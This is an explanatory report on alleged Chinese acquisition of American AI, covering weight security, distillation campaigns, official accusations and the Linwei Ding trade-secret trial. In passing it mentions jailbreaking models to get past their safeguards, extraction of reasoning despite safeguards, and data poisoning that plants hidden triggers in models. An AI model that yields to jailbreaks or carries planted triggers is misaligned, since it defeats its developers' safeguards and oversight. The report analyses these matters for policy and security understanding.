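# Chinese theft of American AI research and how it could make stolen models more effective

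## What can be taken from an AI developer?

American officials and AI companies say that Chinese actors take American artificial intelligence (AI) in three ways: by recruiting insiders, by hacking, and by training their own models on the answers of American ones. The material allegedly taken ranges from closely guarded files to text that any customer can buy. Its usefulness depends heavily on what it is, so it helps to know how a developer builds a modern AI model and what it holds at each stage.

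The models in dispute are mostly large language models, programs that read and write text. A frontier model is among the most capable of its time. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough chips can run the model.

### How developers make and run a frontier model

The developer starts with an architecture, the structure that the weights will fill. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model an enormous dataset, including much of the public internet. The model predicts what comes next in the text, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the next prediction a little better. The model processes text as tokens, units that are often a short word or part of one. RAND, an American research organisation, estimates in a 2024 study of weight security that three words make about four tokens. Pre-training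 gives the model a broad store of facts and patterns, but it is expensive. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the current cost of large training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars.

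A model fresh from pre-training continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers refine it in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good example answers. In reinforcement learning, it tries difficult tasks and earns a reward when it succeeds, often after writing out its reasoning step by step (its chain of thought). A sum is easy to check, but it is much harder to check whether the model has moved an entire codebase into another programming language without breaking any feature. For harder checks like this, developers can use a reward model, which grades another model's answers. According to CNAS, a stronger pre-trained model gains more from post-training, and the improved model then helps produce training material for the next pre-trained model.

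Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. Most leading American developers keep their weights private and sell access through chat products or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive text back. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and then run, modify or inspect them. Private weights can still be kept in more than one building. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its February 2026 risk report that customers can use its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own.

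A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It lets the model edit files or run programs, and it can account for a fair part of what a product does. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, attributes at least some of the abilities of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to its harness rather than the underlying model.

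### What there is to take

**Weights** are the end product of a developer's spending, stored as a file. RAND lists only two other things a thief would need: computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which a skilled thief might work out from the structure of the weights. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so Anthropic's limits on how fast data can leave its sensitive systems make copying them slower and easier to detect. Anthropic also requires a second employee to approve requests for access.

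But the weights have to sit on machines that serve customers around the clock, so a developer cannot disconnect those machines from the internet. A hacker might get in with stolen credentials or through an unknown software flaw, while an employee who already has access would not need to break in. In 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked and could not be recovered. It cited language models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

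Anthropic designed its protections to stop most criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded nation-state attackers with novel techniques and "sophisticated insiders", which it defines broadly enough to include anyone who can request temporary access to systems that process weights. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which summarises the company's next such report, Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop attackers of this calibre. A company gains little by admitting this, which is a reason to believe it, but the admission is not evidence that anyone has stolen weights. Anthropic also expects weights to become a more attractive target, since every step that makes it harder to copy a model through its answers increases the incentive to steal them.

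**Algorithmic insights.** These are the methods and know-how that developers use to build, improve and run models, as distinct from the models themselves. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study, sort them into three categories:

- Pre-training and training-time insights improve the model before or during its main training. One example is the finding that, for a fixed amount of computing, developers had often been building models too large and feeding them too little data.
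- Post-training insights improve a model that already exists, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns their preferences, and the main model then trains against that reward model.
- Inference and deployment insights make a trained model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next stretch of text and the large one checks it, which is quicker than having the large model write everything.

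All three examples have long been public, so a thief would want their unpublished successors. These range from tuning tricks that fit in a few sentences to full training pipelines that may take tens of thousands of lines of code. Size is a poor guide to value. Experts told the RAND team that attention, the central mechanism in the transformer architecture behind today's language models, is compact enough that someone could have given it away in an overheard phone call or at a party.

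Insights sit in code, design documents, chat messages, slides for executives and the heads of researchers, and many people need them to do their jobs. There is therefore no single place to guard. Insights can leave with a departing employee, in a conference conversation, or through a screen that someone else can see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogue 44 methods of attack. The 20 specialists whom RAND consulted around a workshop in May 2025 put human intelligence work, such as bribery, planted job candidates and elicitation, at the top of the list. Their ranking is a good guide to what informed people fear, but weak evidence of how often these attacks happen. Ordinary hacking works too. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in 2023 an intruder reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology.

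Competitors can gain some insights without stealing them. When a company releases a model that visibly reasons before it answers, every competitor learns that the idea works and can try to reproduce it.

**Source code.** Code overlaps with insights because it often contains the most complete version of a method. Many engineers can access it in shared repositories and on their own machines, and it is far smaller than a set of weights. It can also leak by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic published around 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source, across roughly 1,900 files, by uploading the original code to a public software registry along with the finished program. The company called it a packaging mistake caused by human error. The package did not include the weights, but Nolan notes that a competitor could study the code to learn how the harness works and improve its own. Anthropic had made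 a similar mistake with an early version of the tool in February 2025.

**Training data.** The raw text for pre-training is probably the least exclusive thing a developer has, because developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, and a rival can do the same. A rival cannot simply download the cleaned and filtered version, or the material for post-training: worked answers by experts, graded comparisons, and practice environments for reinforcement learning. Outside firms supply part of this material (CNAS names Scale AI and Mechanize), so people the developer does not employ handle some of it, and someone could copy that part from a supplier's storage as well as the developer's.

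Suppliers can also provide access to other assets. In 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's API and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access remained open for several weeks and that nobody took weights or customer data. The contractors could use the models and so obtain their answers.

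**The model's answers.** Answers are the only asset a developer deliberately sends outside the company. Anyone with an account that meets the developer's terms can receive them as plain text. A single answer is worth almost nothing to a rival, but millions of them, chosen to cover particular skills, make a training set. A rival that trains its own model on them doesn't need to steal the weights. Many American developers hide their models' chains of thought because the reasoning is more useful for this training than the result alone.

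Developers do not always know who is collecting their models' outputs. When customers use a developer's own API, the developer can see the account, payment method, network address and pattern of requests. It may see much less when they use the same model through a cloud provider. Amazon, for example, promises its customers that it will not share their inputs or the model's outputs with the model's developer.

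### Why "theft" covers unlike acts

Copying a model's secret weights from a company's servers is a crime. Training a model on another model's outputs is called distillation, and is in itself an ordinary engineering technique. Developers distil their own large models into smaller ones, and OpenAI sells customers tools for doing it. Adversarial distillation means using access the owner has not authorised to distil a model and build a rival. This breaks the provider's contract. It is less clear whether it also breaks the law, which may depend on details such as the use of false identities or stolen payment cards.

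Other cases fall somewhere in between. Researchers who change employers can't be made to leave their years of experience behind, but taking design documents too is a different kind of act. A programmer who reads Claude Code's source after Anthropic itself posted it has not broken into anything.

American politicians tend to use the word "theft" for everything taken from AI developers, including model weights and answers collected from a model. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, although the bill's text, as CNAS quotes it, refers to "the unauthorized acquisition of model capabilities". A White House memorandum of the same month accuses foreign entities of campaigns "to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". The distinction matters in practice as well as in law, because someone who copies the weights has the full model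 as soon as the download finishes. A company that has collected answers must still use them to train its own model, which may pick up some of the original's skills and miss others.

### Three grades of evidence

The claims in this dispute also differ in how well they have been tested. The firmest are verdicts, guilty pleas and judgments, because the defendant had the chance to contest the evidence in court. An indictment is not a court finding, since it states only what prosecutors intend to prove. Even a conviction establishes only what one person did with particular files, not how much an entire industry has copied.

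Most of what the public knows comes from allegations by named companies or agencies. Anthropic, for example, claims that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic is well placed to know because it holds the account and network records, but outsiders cannot inspect them, and Anthropic competes with the companies it names. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* also describes the company as a consistent supporter of export controls and argues that distillation undermines them. The allegation may still be true, but agreement between accusers with separate records is stronger evidence than repetition of one accuser's figures.

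Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what an adversary would have gained by obtaining reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it. They answer that it would have improved every language model the adversary trained afterward. This scenario is hypothetical, and nobody claims that it happened. Experiments can make such a scenario more or less plausible, for instance by measuring how much a small model gains from a larger one's answers, but they cannot show that a particular company did it.

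A single document often contains claims that need different kinds of evidence. Anthropic's reported number of exchanges is an allegation about the past that its records could in principle confirm. The company also warns that foreign laboratories can feed distilled capabilities into military and surveillance systems, but this is a scenario that needs separate evidence.

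## Who accuses China of taking American AI, and how does China answer?

In 2023, the FBI warned that stolen data would feed Chinese AI. Congress, the White House and three security agencies have since accused Chinese companies of copying American AI models themselves, mostly through distillation. They differ a good deal over the Chinese government's part in this.

### From stolen data to copied models

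In January 2023 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told a World Economic Forum panel that Beijing had built its AI ambitions on "massive troves of intellectual property and sensitive data" stolen over the years (Fortune, 2023). He meant stolen information in general, not yet stolen AI. He feared that AI would help China exploit that information and that better hacking would follow. Newsio (2023) quotes a similar warning from that September.

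A month later, Wray spoke alongside the heads of allied agencies about espionage against AI research. According to SC Media, he said AI could find software flaws, write code to exploit them and help with phishing. In February 2024 he told the Munich Security Conference that China was already using stolen AI technology in its hacking, including "to steal yet more AI tech and data", as quoted by Business Insider. Outsiders can do little to check that claim from a speech alone.

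The accusations became more specific after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025. That April, the bipartisan House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used "unlawful model distillation techniques" (quoted in Mahmood 2026, *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*). OpenAI had told the committee that DeepSeek employees got around its safeguards to extract reasoning. When the committee restated its finding a year later, it made the more cautious charge of "adversarial or unauthorized distillation" that violated terms of service.

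The restatement appears in an April 2026 report that also covers chips, chipmaking equipment and cloud computing. One part is titled "What China Must Steal", but the committee says it uses "steal" in a "broader strategic sense". It says some of the conduct is plainly unlawful and some exploits gaps where existing law doesn't clearly apply.

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum known as NSTM-4. He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). He said they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection, Asia Times reports, along with jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. Kratsios acknowledged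 that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, but said the copiers can sell something similar for less.

The charge became stronger as it was repeated. Kratsios himself wrote on X that the campaigns were meant "to steal American AI", as MeriTalk reports. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) changed "foreign entities" to "China" in its headline and described those entities as "cracking into" American networks. The passages quoted from the memorandum describe accounts and prompts, which can be used without breaking into a network.

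On 22 July, White House official Kratsios accused Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). The administration claimed that Moonshot had used Fable's outputs to develop its new model, Kimi K3. The next day, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported researchers' objections that the charge lacked evidence.

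On 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) made a more detailed official accusation. The NSA is America's signals intelligence agency, and CISA is its civilian cybersecurity agency. Their joint advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It also describes "transfer stations", resellers that relay requests to American models and hide who sent them. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to its use without permission, on an industrial scale, and to extract abilities that the American companies restrict.

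### How far do they blame the Chinese government?

The accusations contain four claims, each harder to prove than the one before: Chinese companies copy American models, the Chinese government knows, the government directs the copying, and China could not compete without it. In his speeches, Wray instead accused the Chinese state of hacking.

| Accuser | Companies copy | Government knows | Government directs it | China could not compete without it |
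|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kratsios, NSTM-4 (April 2026) | Yes | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| House Select Committee on the CCP (April 2026) | Yes | Entities answerable to the state can see the traffic | "Strategically directed", but by whom is unclear | Yes, if it also lost foreign chips and equipment |
| NSA, CISA and FBI (September 2026) | Yes | "Likely" | Not claimed | Copying is the "critical core" of development |
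| Mahmood (April 2026) | Yes | Yes | A coordinated campaign with security-service support | Chinese developers cannot train leading models independently |

The agencies write that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a much weaker charge than saying the government directed the copying, since a government can know what its companies are doing and not intervene. The agencies may have intelligence to support their judgment, but their public summary does not include it.

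The House committee concludes that every prompt and answer is accessible to entities answerable to the government, because the resellers it identified send their traffic over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, and Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the state. The networks alone probably don't provide that access, because a carrier can usually see where encrypted traffic goes without being able to read it. Officials could still demand the text from a reseller. The committee's argument shows how the government could find out, but doesn't establish that it did.

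Mahmood, who writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, makes the strongest claim of state direction. He alleges a coordinated campaign to steal and sabotage American AI, supported by the CCP's "national security apparatus". His evidence includes the conviction of a Chinese intelligence officer who stole aviation secrets, phishing attempts against OpenAI by a Chinese group, and a Chinese law requiring citizens to assist state intelligence work. He also cites state subsidies for data centres and reports that DeepSeek researchers had to hand in their passports.

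These examples make state involvement in some theft of AI quite plausible. China's government has run industrial espionage before and has an obvious interest in this industry. But none of the examples connects the security services to the accounts that collected Claude's or GPT's answers. Companies trying to catch up with richer rivals also have commercial reasons to copy, so several could behave similarly without a central plan. Elsewhere in the same brief, Mahmood says more carefully that developers "often" act with the party's backing or support.

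On the fourth claim, the House committee says that "China could not field a competitive AI industry" without four things together: imported chipmaking equipment, restricted American chips reached through foreign cloud services, imported high-bandwidth memory and stolen model capabilities. It does not say what would happen if China lost only the stolen capabilities. In the same report, the committee credits China with some of the best AI engineering talent in the world.

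The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the scale of a campaign can show only how hard a company tried to collect answers, not how much of the finished model's ability came from them.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew a different conclusion on the day the advisory appeared, suggesting that copying keeps China competitive but prevents it from taking the lead. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," he said, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

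### What Beijing and the companies say

China's government has called the accusations unfounded and defended distillation as normal. The day after the advisory came out, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation. She also said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), so her reply hardly rebutted their details.

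The commerce ministry gave a longer answer the same day, which Xinhua reported in *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. It said that distillation is a neutral technique companies around the world use to learn from one another's models, and that Washington was smearing a common practice to protect its monopoly in computing power and data. It also accused the United States of double standards, because some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models.

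The argument that everyone distills has some merit. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, told Bloomberg that his company uses distillation to improve its own models. But the comparison leaves out permission. DeepSeek released R1's weights and expressly allows others to use the model for distillation, whereas the American companies forbid rivals to train on their models' answers. As reported by Xinhua, the ministry doesn't address the accusations about false accounts and resellers, which are the hardest to answer by saying that everyone distills.

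After American officials raised the possibility of investigations and sanctions in July, the ministry also accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). It repeated the threat in September, while offering "constructive and professional discussions" on AI between the two governments.

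The accused companies have said much less. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported Anthropic's allegation in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had extracted Claude's capabilities. Alibaba had not responded to Global Times when the article came out. The article relied instead on Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the September advisory.

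One Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, did answer Kratsios in July. He pointed out that Fable had come out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness world record. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* (2026), a short item from a Chinese financial news site, reports his reply. If his dates are right, Moonshot is very unlikely to have built K3 from scratch on Fable's answers, but it could still have added some of them late in post-training. The dates also don't address Kratsios's separate allegation that Moonshot had an internal platform for distilling American models.

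On 10 September Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers. It said Moonshot had kept at least some of the exchanges for training. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and that DeepSeek did not reply to an inquiry made outside office hours. Silence is weak evidence of guilt, particularly from companies facing possible sanctions, but it leaves Anthropic's account without a detailed answer.

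### Why would China steal AI, and why might it hesitate?

Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, argues in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026) that American and Chinese companies have different goals. American companies want the most capable system, whatever it costs, while Chinese companies want wide adoption and offer free models that are good enough for many uses. Many of the accusers assume that China wants whatever the leading American companies have, which Lohn told a congressional commission on 30 April 2026 was a mistake.

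Beijing's own restrictions support his case. American companies refuse to serve China, but China's internet censorship also blocks their services. After Washington loosened its controls on some chips, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate, a week before Lohn's testimony, that China had bought none of them. Lohn attributes this to a policy of building up domestic suppliers, even if this causes shortages.

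In its report from the same month, however, the House committee says that Beijing had approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and that more than 400,000 could reportedly arrive. Both accounts can be true, because approval does not mean the companies bought the chips. The committee also quotes Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, saying the purpose of importing "is to catch up better". Beijing seems willing to use American technology as long as China does not come to depend on it.

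Security is another reason to hesitate. A foreign supplier could cut off access in a crisis, or a model could carry its developer's political views or a hidden trigger. Lohn cites research in which 250 documents were enough to plant such a trigger. He also notes that Claude Code's leaked source contained a routine for poisoning models built to copy it. A government with these worries has reason to distrust a stolen model even after getting it to run.

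Lohn, however, sees several motives for theft, some of them new. Copying can help China's industry produce cheap models, which take customers from American companies and weaken Washington's leverage as a technology supplier. He says even large American companies use Chinese models, because they can run them on their own servers and keep sensitive data to themselves. A copy can win customers without matching the original if it is cheap and good enough.

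The newer motives for theft come from cybersecurity, where the best models have begun to give their users a tactical advantage. In April, Anthropic was not selling Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities, on the open market. Lohn argued that China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. AI companies also hold records of thousands of unfixed software flaws that their models have found, which a spy service could use without copying a model.

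The likely thief and method depend on the motive. A company that wants a cheaper chatbot can get much of what it needs by collecting answers from a model already on sale. An intelligence service that wants to understand an unreleased model, or obtain the flaws that model has found, has more reason to hack the developer or recruit someone inside. Lohn accepts that China is actively trying to acquire American expertise, chips and models, but he doesn't argue that its industry depends on theft. He told the commission that Chinese systems are "impressively capable", however much of their progress came from theft, and that they have tended to trail the American leaders by about half a year.

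## What has been proved about stolen trade secrets and stolen weights?

The strongest public evidence that someone took American AI secrets for a business in China comes from the trial of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Ding copied documents about the company's AI supercomputers while arranging a new career in China. He has seven convictions for stealing trade secrets and is appealing. The documents did not include model weights. As of early December 2026, no court, government or company has publicly confirmed that China has stolen the weights of a frontier model.

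### What did Ding copy?

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, and Ding helped make this efficient on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers use. The job gave him access to confidential designs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying them on 21 May 2022. For almost a year, he pasted material from Google's internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those to a personal cloud account.

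Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that the government counted 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages. Prosecutors claimed that only 105 of these documents, about 2,400 pages, were trade secrets, so accounts of the case give very different totals. The jury voted on seven categories of secrets, so its verdict doesn't show whether it accepted all 105.

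Three of the categories concern Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU): its internal specifications, the machines and systems that Google builds around it, and the software that divides work among the chips. Two cover Google's GPU systems and their software. The other two cover a network card that moves data quickly between machines, and its software. Together the documents describe how to build and run a supercomputer that can train a large model, but they would not give anyone a trained model.

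It is also unclear how much the documents alone would have helped a competitor. Steve Novak, an expert witness for Ding's defence, told the jury he found it "very implausible" that someone could use them to replicate Google's system or even parts of it. An engineer who had worked on the system could have filled some gaps from memory. But a Chinese company that turned Ding down for a job told his recruiter that Google's engineers may not adapt well elsewhere, because Google builds most of its infrastructure itself.

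### Who was meant to benefit?

Ding had been in touch with a recruiter in China since 2020, according to The Wire China's account of the trial. In May 2022, the month of the first uploads, he had a video call with Yuan Ye, chairman of the Beijing startup Rongshu. In June Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. Two months later Yuan asked him to tell the company's engineers about Google's internal document library. Ding said it would be better to discuss it after he got back. He added that the documents were confidential, but that an employee's knowledge was no longer confidential after the employee left.

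Ding spent the following winter in China, where he and Yuan planned a supercomputer for training language models and looked for investors. Three large investment firms declined. One wanted more detail about how the system would work, which Google's documents might have supplied. Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and set up his own company, Zhisuan, which joined a startup programme run by the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus. That November, just after MiraclePlus took a 7% stake in Zhisuan, Ding offered on stage in Beijing to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform while he was still a Google employee.

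Prosecutors said Ding also deceived MiraclePlus. They said he sent the firm a video that presented Google's technology as his own product, and created an email address in a Google vice president's name to make it appear that the vice president was offering him a reference.

Prosecutors gave the jury no evidence that Ding had forwarded the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them. "He apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did," his lawyer said in closing, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The judge later found that Ding had built nothing from the documents and seemed unable to make his company work, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

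Some know-how may still have reached China. MiraclePlus watched the video, and Ding could have explained Google's methods in conversation without sending any files. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, and had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI searched his home the day before the flight, which may be one reason the evidence does not show anyone using the files in China.

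### Why did the espionage convictions fall?

On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. Prosecutors had charged him with one count of theft and one count of economic espionage for each category of secrets. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or an organisation or agent working for one. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

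On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven of the former Google engineer's espionage convictions but upheld the seven for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

The main problem was that the charges covered copying between June 2022 and April 2023, but the best evidence that Ding wanted to work with the Chinese state came from later in 2023. In the autumn he sought investment from a state-owned company in Shanghai and named Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer maker, as a prospective customer. Around December he applied to a government talent programme, promising to help China build computing infrastructure of international standard. Chhabria said at a hearing that it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October.

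Prosecutors replied that Ding could have had the plan from the start. They also argued that his December 2023 download continued the same crime, and that part of the theft therefore came after his approaches to the state. But they had not told the jury that the download was itself a theft, and the judge would not let them change their case afterwards.

The judge also saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. He wrote that, at most, Ding had by late 2023 "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

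Prosecutors did not have to show that Beijing ordered or even knew about the theft. Chhabria ruled before the trial that the law does not require a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate the crime, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors had to prove only Ding's state of mind, and they still fell short. The case is therefore not proof of a Chinese state operation, because prosecutors did not have to establish one and the convictions no longer stand.

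On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. Ding was appealing his conviction in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

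The sanctions, announced on 19 October, cover Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment vehicles linked to MiraclePlus. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The law behind the sanctions applies to foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of trade secrets. The executive branch imposed the sanctions, and no court has found that MiraclePlus knew about the theft. The firm may have been one of Ding's victims if he fooled it with a false reference and a borrowed product.

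### What other cases are there?

In an earlier case, Xiaolang Zhang, an Apple engineer who was leaving for the Chinese carmaker XPeng, pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing trade secrets from Apple's self-driving car project. His plea did not establish that XPeng received or used the material.

The Justice Department has also struggled to prove state involvement outside AI. In July 2026 it dropped its case against the Pangang Group companies, which concerned trade secrets for making a white pigment, one week into the trial and without giving a reason. The case was the first prosecution of a Chinese state-owned company under the Economic Espionage Act, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

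American companies also accuse engineers of taking secrets to American rivals. Anthony Levandowski, who worked on Google's self-driving cars before joining Uber, pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and was sentenced to 18 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. His sentence was longer than Ding's, although his case involved no foreign recipient. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken secrets about its Grok models before a planned move to OpenAI. These disputes aren't evidence about China, but they show that an engineer who takes files to a new job may simply want to be useful there.

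### What have hackers reached?

The clearest disclosed attempt by suspected Chinese hackers against an American AI developer appears to have failed. In October 2024 OpenAI said that a group known as SweetSpecter had sent phishing emails to its employees. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem and attached a file containing malware. Opening it would have let the attacker run commands on the computer, take screenshots and copy data. OpenAI said its defences had kept the emails out of employees' corporate inboxes.

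OpenAI described the group as a suspected China-based adversary, which does not establish who employs the hackers. That May, the security company Proofpoint had described a similar campaign that used the same malware. The campaign appeared to target fewer than ten people, all connected with a single leading American AI organisation. Proofpoint thought the hackers were probably seeking non-public information about generative AI. Neither company reported that they obtained it.

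The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. In 2026, contractors used Anthropic's Mythos Preview without permission, but they did not take its weights, and reporting on the incident describes no Chinese connection.

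The public record contains no confirmed Chinese theft of frontier weights. It does contain a probable Chinese attempt that failed, and some successful intrusions by other people.

Gladstone AI, an American consultancy that has written about AI risks for the State Department, has passed on a far stronger claim from anonymous insiders, who say that thieves regularly steal the weights of leading models. Insiders could well know about incidents that their employers have kept quiet, and such thefts are plausible because Anthropic has admitted that it could not stop the most capable state hackers. But outsiders can't tell whether these people saw evidence of a theft or inferred it from weak security. An engineer's reasonable guess that "they must have our weights by now" can sound like a report of a theft after a consultancy and a few news articles have repeated it.

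The accusations about distillation make it slightly less likely that China's AI companies get a regular supply of stolen weights. A company that already had the weights could generate as many answers as it liked on its own chips, without proxy accounts, resellers or the risk of a ban. An intelligence service might still have stolen weights and kept them without telling DeepSeek or Moonshot. The claim of regular theft remains possible but unconfirmed, and "regularly" is the part with the least support.

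### How much does silence tell us?

If China had stolen a model, the public might not hear about it, because the victim might not notice the theft. Google's monitoring software records about six million uploads and downloads a day, but it raised no alarm during a year of uploads by Ding. His copying and pasting had removed the authors' names and folder locations that the software checked for.

Google noticed 66 further files in December 2023. When an investigator called, Ding denied that he was looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted all confidential material. The investigator closed the case. Google did not search his records and find the earlier uploads until three weeks later, when someone outside the company told it about the presentation in Beijing. Without that tip, Ding might have reached China before Google knew what he had taken.

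Weights would be harder to steal this way, because a frontier model's file is far larger than a collection of PDFs and few employees need a copy. But a skilled state hacker would probably hide the theft better than Ding did.

A company that discovers a theft may not disclose it. OpenAI's executives told employees about the 2023 intrusion but did not inform the public or the FBI, according to The New York Times. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer information and posed no threat to national security. A company whose weights were stolen would have another reason to keep quiet, because the news could frighten investors and customers. Intelligence agencies that learn of a theft might also stay silent to protect their source.

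The two leaks that RAND cited, of Meta's and Mistral's models, became known because people posted the models online. A government that stole weights for its own use would have no reason to post them, so we can infer little about how often spies succeed from the number of known leaks.

Silence still isn't evidence of theft, since there would also be nothing to announce if every attempt had failed or if China had never tried very hard. Some companies and officials also have reasons to disclose a theft. Anthropic has publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation while arguing for export controls, and a proven theft of weights would strengthen that argument considerably. Because Anthropic hasn't announced one, it is less likely to know of one, though perhaps not by much, given how embarrassing the admission would be.

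### Should employers suspect Chinese staff?

Ding's case has intensified the argument over how strictly AI companies should screen the people they hire. Supporters of stricter screening cite China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. An engineer in California who doesn't want to spy may have parents in China whom officials can visit to put pressure on him. According to the indictment, the Chinese state also rewards researchers abroad for bringing their knowledge to China, through talent programmes that offer salaries, research funds and laboratory space.

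A single person with the right access can do great damage, so this argument does not depend on most Chinese employees being disloyal. RAND's experts put bribery and planted job candidates among the methods they feared most. If a foreign intelligence service concentrates on people with family or financial ties to its country, a company can reasonably help those employees resist pressure and ask about the ties before granting access to its most valuable files.

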